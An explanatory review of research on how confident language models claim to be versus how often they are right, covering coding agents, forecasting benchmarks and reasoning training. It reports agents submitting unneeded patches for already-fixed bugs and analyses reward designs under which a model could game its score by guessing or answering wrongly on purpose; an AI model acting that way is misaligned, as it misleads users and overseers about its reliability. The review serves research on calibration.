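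When a model failed an issue all five times, its patches were much more alike than patches for unrelated issues. Mehta concludes that the model misread the issue in the same way each time. That probably explains many cases, but faulty tests could produce the same pattern by rejecting the same correct patch five times. There were eight issues that no model solved, and OpenAI found that faulty tests were common among issues that models often fail.

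Two changes to the prompt did little to help. Asking GPT-5 to explain its interpretation of the bug before editing raised its pass rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, and the same request barely changed Claude's. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its pass rate was 44.0%, although the number of issues with five failed patches fell from 19 to 16.

Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for code in which the bug was already fixed. The correct response was to submit nothing, but the models submitted changes in 60% (GPT-5) to 90% of runs. Like the requests to prove false theorems, this test doesn't separate overconfidence from obedience, because a bug report implies that there is something to fix. Mehta counted any change as a failure, so an agent that added only a harmless test would have failed.

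### Unfamiliar languages and weaker models

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models for it with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o. Models were also more overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL and Prolog, than in Python or JavaScript.

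The graphs of confidence and accuracy support this pattern better than the statistical tests do. The main correlations use the difference between the percentage confidence a model stated and a confidence score based on which of two questions it was more confident about, not the difference between confidence and accuracy. The difference between the two confidence measures was larger where performance was better, whereas a Dunning–Kruger effect would predict more overconfidence where performance was worse.

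The paper also gives the same correlations and p-values for its comparisons across models and across languages. A correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages would have a p-value of about 0.00000002, which matches the reported value, but across six models the p-value would be about 0.07.

The scores from paired questions can't measure overconfidence either. The researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so they show only how confident a model was on one question relative to another. Subtracting accuracy from such a score has no clear meaning.

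The pattern in the graphs may have a simpler explanation. If a model states about the same confidence in every language, its overconfidence must be greatest where its accuracy is lowest. According to the paper, the effect in people may also be statistical. Under either explanation, high stated confidence is least reliable in the languages a model handles badly.

Results for rare programming languages can't be used to estimate how overconfident a model would be on post-cutoff problems in a common language. Rare languages are unfamiliar to models but not new. COBOL, for example, is decades old, so models have probably seen some of it in training, though much less of it than of Python. With a post-cutoff Python problem, the model knows the language well and only the problem is new.

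## Questions about events after training

A model cannot have memorised the result of an election or football match held after its training data ends, so forecasting questions about such events test its confidence on new material. Models have been overconfident in several of these tests. However, the largest calibration error reported here, for GPT-5.2 on the KalshiBench test, seems to come mostly from a mix-up about what the model's confidence numbers meant.

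### Uncertainty in the world

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so any uncertainty about it comes from the solver. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a perfect system would always answer such a problem correctly with 100% confidence. Part of the uncertainty about a future event comes from the world itself, so even an ideal forecaster will often be wrong. Frequent mistakes therefore indicate overconfidence only if they are more frequent than the forecaster's stated confidence implies.

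Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. If they have to choose "yes" or "no", both choose "yes", and both have a 60% chance of being right. Their accuracy is the same, but Bob's confidence is 40 points too high. The expected Brier score shows the difference:

Alice: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

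Bob: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40

A single event can't show which forecast was better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that researchers see only what happened, not the correct probability, so they need many questions to measure calibration. Even with 300 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

Nobody knows how accurate an ideal forecaster would be. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. It discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3% to 6%. That small gap could mean that forecasts were already close to the limit, but the essay argues against this reading, partly because sports leagues deliberately keep their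 contests even. A limit on accuracy would not prevent a forecaster from being well calibrated.

The format also limits how overconfident a model can look. Most forecasting questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and its confidence gap can't be much more than 50 points. Gaps on these questions are therefore not directly comparable to gaps on tests like Humanity's Last Exam, where o1's was 85 points.

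### KalshiBench

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Nel randomly chose 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff listed for the five models tested. Sports made up 28% of the questions and politics 18%. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the 300 questions.

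Each model received the question and the rules for settling it. It had to reason, answer "yes" or "no", and then rate from 0 to 100 its confidence that the answer was "yes". It was also told to be calibrated.

The five models had similar accuracy, from 64% to 69%, but their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5% for GPT-5.2-XHigh, which used extended reasoning. Nel concluded that all five were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse, perhaps because a model that reasons at length collects arguments for its first guess. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%.

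Even taken at face value, these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Nel did not test GPT-5.2 with less reasoning and the other models came from different companies. Nel also describes Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 as reasoning-enhanced, but their ECE was almost the same as that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which Nel does not describe that way.

### What GPT-5.2's numbers meant

A model that followed the prompt and thought an event had a 10% chance would answer "no" and write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were above 50%. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", the model contradicted its own answer at least 230 times. GPT-5.2 much more likely wrote its confidence in its own answer, so "no" with 90 would mean it was 90% confident the event would not happen.

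Nel calculates calibration by treating the numbers as probabilities of "yes". The paper's reliability table shows this. It sorts the numbers into ten bins and gives an "accuracy" for each. Multiplying GPT-5.2's "accuracy" in each bin by the number of answers there, then adding the results, gives 121, which is exactly the number of questions with the outcome "yes" (40%). But GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly (65%).

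Such a mix-up can make a model look far more overconfident than it is. Suppose a model answers "no" to 100 questions, writes 90 each time, and is right about 85 of them. It is overconfident by 5 points. An analyst who took the numbers as probabilities of "yes" would see 100 events forecast at 90%, of which only 15 happened, and calculate an error of 75 points.

Two other figures in the paper fit this explanation. One table shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7% of the time when its confidence was above 90%. Another lists it as right only 33.7% of the time in almost the same range, which would mean it was wrong about 66% of the time. The figures are compatible if the first is the share of answers that were wrong and the second is the share of events that happened. Even a 27.7% error rate is far too high for answers with an average confidence of about 96%.

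The mix-up seems to affect four of the five models. The table compares how often each model answered "yes" with how often its number was above 50%. The two rates should be about equal if a model followed the prompt.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers above 50% | Published ECE (%) | Mean confidence in own answer (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 12.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 4.5 |
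| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 28.4 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 29.8 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 69 | 299 | 39.5 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 29.7 | 81.7 | 65.7 | 16.0 |

The mean confidence comes from a separate table in the paper. Its values match those calculated from the bins if each number below 50% is subtracted from 100%, so that 10% becomes 90%. This conversion gives the model's confidence in its own answer under either reading of the prompt, provided that its stated confidence in that answer was never below 50%.

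On this reading, all five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2's gap is about 15 points, close to Qwen3's 16. The published ranking partly measures how well the models followed the instruction about the confidence number. Claude mostly followed it, so its ECE of 12.0% is probably about right, although chance alone would produce 6 or 7 points with about 30 answers in each bin.

The new reading also changes the comparison with a constant forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.24. Under this reading, a rough estimate from the paper's tables puts GPT-5.2's score at about 0.25 instead of 0.433, and DeepSeek's at about 0.22 instead of 0.339. DeepSeek therefore probably beat the constant forecast too, not only Claude.

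The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the three largest gaps. This is weak evidence that reasoning widens the gap, because these models also differ from the other two in developer and training.

All this is inferred from the published tables. At the end of January 2026, Nel had posted only the original version of the paper, dated 17 December 2025. The models' full responses would show whether the inference is right. If GPT-5.2 explained why an event was unlikely, answered "no" and then wrote 90, the 90 was its confidence in "no".

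### Live tests

KalshiBench tested models on events that had already happened, which is valid only if their training data ends before the outcomes. In a live test, researchers record forecasts before anyone knows the result, so models can search for news without finding the answer. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, one study found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to ignore outcomes they knew.

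Prophet Arena, the live test run by Yang, Mahns and colleagues, also uses Kalshi, but its results look very different from KalshiBench's. It covers 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, each with several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular team will win a championship. Every model received the same news reports and current market prices, and the researchers excluded forecasts made less than three hours before the result.

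| Forecaster | ECE (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 0.184 |
| Grok-4 | 4.3 | 0.189 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.0 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 6.9 | 0.187 |

These errors are small, and all five models were better calibrated than the market. But the models were given the market price, so they could have reached an error of about 7% by copying it. Many of the questions also have obvious answers, since most teams have little chance of winning a championship, and a model can easily be calibrated on those. Prophet Arena shows that models can state sensible probabilities when they have good information, but it can't show how well they would do without it.

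ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

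The institute's reports give Brier scores and rankings, not calibration errors, but a low Brier score limits how badly calibrated a system can be. An RMS calibration error of 40 percentage points would add 0.16 to the score, about twice the superforecasters' total. This limit is rough because ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty.

A system can also get its calibration from other people's forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, so its success is little evidence of the confidence that one model would state on its own.

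Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots, and the results suggest that the bots' probabilities are miscalibrated. In an analysis of two quarterly tournaments, fitting a curve to correct the bots' stated probabilities improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. Because this correction improves only calibration, the gain is equivalent to removing a root-mean-square calibration error of about 13 percentage points.

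According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 47% of the top 15 bots in the autumn 2025 tournament set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower-ranked half of the winners. The review's explanation is that one misunderstanding at very high confidence can wipe out a season's gains. It does not specify whether the bots' probabilities were too extreme or too cautious.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration on live events. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models against a bookmaker on the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. With so few matches, only large differences between models are meaningful.

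Weaker evidence comes from *GlassBallAI* (2026), a forum post by the creator of a dataset of Gemini's forecasts about financial markets from February to May 2026. The forecasts had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.7%. Only about 28% of those with 80% to 90% confidence were correct, though the creator warns that this group was small.

### Before and after the cutoff

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared models' forecasts of events from before and after the training cutoff, using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. Half of the events ended by 31 December 2024 and the other half on or after 30 June 2025. The models saw only the question. These are the results for Claude Opus, with the Brier score split into its three parts:

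| Part of the score | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The reliability figures correspond to RMS calibration errors of about 15% and 11%. Opus was therefore no worse calibrated on the later events, and perhaps better, although the confidence intervals overlap. However, it was worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

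The two sets contain different questions, and the later ones may have been easier. Two Qwen models serve as a check because Li and colleagues state that both sets came after those models' cutoff of October 2023. The Qwen models' Brier scores also improved on the later set, by 0.021 and 0.030. The four Claude models improved by 0.010 to 0.031, so crossing the cutoff had no obvious effect of its own.

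The later set was also not entirely new to every model. Li and colleagues list January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so about 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered were about events before its cutoff.

A more basic problem is that the models seem to have memorised few of the earlier outcomes. Opus's Brier score on the earlier set was 0.207, only slightly better than the 0.233 that a constant forecast would have scored. If Opus had remembered most of the outcomes, its score would have been close to zero. The comparison therefore can't show what happens to confidence when a model can no longer rely on memorised answers.

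Memory seemed to help with prominent events. On the earlier set, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded ones, but on the later set they did worse on the heavily traded ones. Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 better on heavily traded questions in the earlier set and 0.019 worse in the later set.

Models can also be wrong about what they remember. Yang, Mahns and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before their training cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but almost all of their memories of weather and politics were false. A model may therefore not know about an event from before its cutoff, and a false memory can make it overconfident.

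Recurring questions would allow a closer match. Kalshi and similar markets regularly repeat questions, such as what the highest temperature in Miami will be or which song will be number one. A researcher could use identical wording for dates before and after a model's cutoff and compare the confidence gaps. The questions would be about equally difficult for someone who did not know the outcomes, so a larger gap after the cutoff would be better evidence that novelty causes overconfidence.

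Other post-cutoff questions ask about facts that have changed, such as who holds an office, so the model may have learned an answer that used to be right. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) found that question-answering systems became less accurate on such facts. Lowering the systems' confidence by the same amount for every question improved calibration, but lowering it more for facts likely to have changed worked better. The study used confidence scores computed from the systems, not confidence they stated in words, and the systems were much older than today's frontier models.

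## How reasoning training changes stated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages guessing, but the reward doesn't depend directly on the confidence a model states, and studies have found different effects on that confidence. On moderately hard questions, models that explore alternatives before answering are usually better calibrated than similar models that don't. But reasoning models are less likely to decline a question that has no answer, and in one experiment ordinary reinforcement learning led a small model to state about 100% confidence in everything.

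### Why the usual reward encourages guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

A reward that gives no credit for abstaining and no penalty for wrong answers favours an answer with a 1% chance of being right over "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still give confident wrong answers after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, give no credit for abstaining. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing, even without meaning to.

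They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the prompt, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right (%) | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |
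| 75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 60 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which seems to be a slip. With that penalty, answering would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 67%.

However, rewarding a model for answering doesn't necessarily raise its stated confidence. Suppose two models give identical answers, but one states 10% confidence after each and the other states 99%. If the reward depends only on the answers, both models get the same reward. Kalai and colleagues also separate the decision to answer from stated confidence. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, which it can do without stating a number.

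OpenAI's o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, but o3 stated much lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. The incentive to guess explains why models answer questions they can't solve, but only experiments can show how training changes their stated confidence.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual questions and four of harder multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model worked out an answer, reasoned about its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

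The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three they had better Brier scores but lower AUROC. These are the results for three of the pairs on NonambigQA, the harder of the two factual sets:

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 51.7 | 29.7 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 49.1 | 19.5 | 0.749 |
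| GLM-4 | No | 64.0 | 24.6 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 57.0 | 20.9 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | No | 51.1 | 30.2 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 45.2 | 28.8 | 0.743 |

The reasoning models in these pairs were less accurate, so their lower calibration errors did not come from getting more answers right. If every model was overconfident at every confidence level, the figures imply that the reasoning models' mean confidence was 7 to 13 points lower.

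In the main tables, two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures in all 16 entries, so one row was probably copied from the other by mistake. This could affect six of the 36 comparisons, including the only ones that used the same model with and without reasoning, which compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes. The other pairs still support the conclusion.

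To find out which part of the chain of thought mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's own chains and asked it for its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 did the more delicate editing. The results on NonambigQA were:

| Chain of thought | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.1 | 19.5 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 49.4 | 18.7 | 0.718 |
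| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 50.0 | 26.2 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 50.0 | 34.1 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 45.7 | 35.9 | 0.618 |

Removing the passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked raised the calibration error almost as much as removing the whole chain of thought. AUROC fell only slightly, which suggests that these passages mainly kept the model's confidence down and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but better at telling the two apart. On the other factual set, TriviaQA, it then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95%, where it was usually right, or 65%, where it was usually wrong.

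These edits show that the model's stated confidence depends on the text before it, but not that the original text reflected real doubt. A chain edited to contain only support for the final answer would probably make any reader more confident, including a model that had never considered an alternative.

Exploratory reasoning can also improve calibration in models without reasoning training. When Yoon and colleagues showed three such models examples of it, GLM-4's calibration error on NonambigQA fell from 33.8% to 12.6%, and the errors of the other two fell by 4 to 5 points. Some of the benefit of reasoning training therefore comes from the kind of text it teaches a model to write, and a prompt can produce similar text. Making a model reason longer by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning chain did not reliably improve calibration.

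On LifeEval, too, confidence tracked the chance of being right more closely in reasoning models (an average correlation of 0.94) than in chat models (0.48).

### Problems with several solutions

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that ask for every valid solution. Despite the title, the study found that long reasoning reduced overconfidence. One task is to find all the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 6, the solutions are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. A model that lists only {1, 5} has given a valid solution but found only a third of them. If it states 95% confidence, Guan and colleagues count it as overconfident by 62 points.

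They compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair reasoning briefly and the other at length: Qwen3-8B without and with thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. On the other task, drawing up timetables, all three models that reasoned briefly had calibration errors above 78%. Long reasoning reduced the error in every pair, to below 10% for o4-mini, but the two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 56%. Longer chains of reasoning were also associated with lower confidence. As the problems became more complex, the models that reasoned at length became less confident, while the confidence of the others hardly fell.

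The size of these errors depends on whether the models' stated confidence referred to how complete their lists were or to how many of the listed answers were correct. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B found 21% of the valid subsets, and 86% of the subsets it listed were correct. Its calibration error of 68% implies a mean confidence of about 90%, which is far too high for completeness but only about 4 points too high for correctness. On timetables, where 55% of its listed answers were correct, it would be overconfident by about 32 points even if its confidence referred only to correctness.

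### Evidence that reasoning training hurts

Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's stated confidence even when that confidence doesn't affect the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and asked the model for a confidence number only when they tested it.

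On HotpotQA, training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 53% to 37%. The trained model's ECE of 37%, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence. Before training, the model's mean confidence was probably about 93%, so the ECE fell only because accuracy rose.

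On six other question sets, training barely changed average accuracy (53.3% before, 53.9% after), but the ECE rose from 40% to 46%. These scores again match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. The harm from higher confidence was most visible where training had barely improved accuracy.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions that they should not answer directly. It includes 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, some contain a false assumption, and others lack necessary information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers created similar questions in mathematics and science by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

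Two models with added reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Allowing the models to reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them worse at abstaining.

Two reasoning models are a small sample, and both learned from examples of reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that the reinforcement learning stage reduced abstention. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

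The models often gave a firm answer even when their chains of thought expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones.

### Confidence before and after solving

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models how likely they were to solve a problem, had them attempt it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be correct. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

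| Model | Questions | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 34.1 | 47.2 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
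| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 48.3 | 28.6 | 0.679 | 0.690 |

Solving the problem first usually helped or made little difference. The exception was Claude on logic, where calibration error rose by 13 points, more than the margins of error can explain. Its AUROC also fell, but that might be due to chance. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning sometimes creates false certainty.

This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because Kale limited each response to 450 tokens, roughly 300 words. Some logic puzzles need far more than that, so some responses may have ended before reaching a solution. The experiment also compares the same model at two moments and does not vary its training.

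Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. Models were most confident when they had invented a fact or misused a theorem, with average confidence of 84% before answering and 76% after. They were least confident when the facts were sound but the reasoning was flawed. Working through a problem may therefore reveal a difficult deduction more readily than a misremembered fact.

On 201 questions about local news in Marathi, an Indian language, both models were worse calibrated than on ordinary trivia. Answering first still reduced the ECE, from 42.1% to 28.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 37.8% to 25.5% for Claude. Translating the ordinary questions into Marathi had little effect on calibration, so the language alone doesn't explain the larger calibration errors. Obscure facts are a more likely cause, though the local questions differed in other ways too.

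### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

Another way to improve a model's reasoning is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and training moves its output probabilities at each step towards those of a teacher model. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the teacher and student are copies of the same model. The teacher sees extra material, such as a worked solution, while the student sees only the question.

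If the response ends with a confidence number, the student learns to copy that too. A teacher that has seen the solution has good reason to write a number close to 100%, but the student doesn't have the solution and learns the certainty without the evidence for it. These are the results for one such method, SDFT:

| Model and task | Mean confidence before → after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) | Gap before → after (points) |
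|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 → 97.2 | 31.0 → 49.1 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 67.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 → 88.2 | 33.8 → 45.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 → 98.1 | 54.4 → 67.6 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the confidence gap shrank after distillation in all four cases, and also in all four with a second method, although they write that distillation widens the gap. Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more, so calibration did not get worse overall on the tasks used for training.

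Models sometimes got worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, mainly because the model gave nearly all its answers the same confidence.

Higher confidence is a bigger problem when accuracy doesn't rise with it. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B got 36.7% of chemistry questions right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 59.9%, which implies a mean confidence of about 97%.

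### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured confidence differently. Yoon and colleagues asked every model to think about its confidence and choose a level, whereas *AbstentionBench* measures whether a model expresses doubt without being asked for a number. A model could give a firm answer to an unanswerable question and still rate that answer at 40% if asked, so both findings can be true of the same model. Researchers could check this by asking for a number after each response in *AbstentionBench*.

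The type of reasoning also matters. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues' model wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question on average, which left little room for the alternatives and backtracking that lowered confidence in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. This could explain why this training led to constant certainty while models that wrote long, exploratory chains became more cautious. The experiments also differ in other ways, so a proper test would vary the length and style of the reasoning while keeping the model and questions fixed.

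Task type explains the results less fully. When a model tries to recall a name, it may also produce other candidates, which lower its confidence. In a logic puzzle, one false deduction can lead to a complete solution that looks consistent. That could account for Claude's result on logic, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated on the same puzzles.

The encouraging results apply less well to harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 4% on TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, and 20% on NonambigQA, where it got 49% right. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely stated confidence below 55%. A model that never went below that level would be overconfident by at least 47 points on a test where it got 8% right, as o1 did on Humanity's Last Exam. Exploratory reasoning can lower confidence from 85% to 70% and greatly improve calibration on ordinary questions,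 but a model at 70% is still far too confident when almost every answer is wrong.

Results on harder or newer material are less encouraging. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their own success on long coding tasks. On KalshiBench, the models with extended reasoning had the largest confidence gaps, though they also differed from the others in developer and training.

### Rewarding an honest number

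Damani and colleagues also tested a remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which makes the confidence number part of the reward. For each training question:

1. The model reasons and gives an answer.
2. It analyses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer and sets z to 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.
4. The model receives the reward z − (q − z)², and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

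The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. It leaves the reward for a confident right answer unchanged but makes a confident wrong answer expensive:

| Stated confidence (%) | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

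The last expression is largest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 90% gives an expected reward of 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, while stating 30% gives 0.09.

If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model would lower its expected reward by giving a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to get right. With a reward based only on the Brier score, a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

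The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it would not work in place of the Brier term because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A model would therefore earn more by being deliberately wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, which would be the case on nearly all very hard problems.

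### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to deal with missing information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets it had not trained on, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and obscure facts.

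| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE (%) | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: ECE (%) | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the unfamiliar sets, it halved the untrained model's calibration error, though the resulting ECE of 21% is still large. It also improved discrimination on those sets, so it did more than lower every confidence number by the same amount. The Brier score there was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

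The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the RLCR model skipped that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9%. When the model with ordinary training added the analysis, its error fell only from 37% to 34%. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference to calibration.

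The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent across repeated attempts. If only one answer can be right, the confidence a model gives to its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar sets they were often higher, so it was giving too much confidence to contradictory answers.

These sets were unfamiliar only in that the model had not trained on them with RLCR. The problems predated its training cutoff, and it answered more than half of them correctly on average. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained with RLCR would recognise that it was almost certain to fail on an open research problem.

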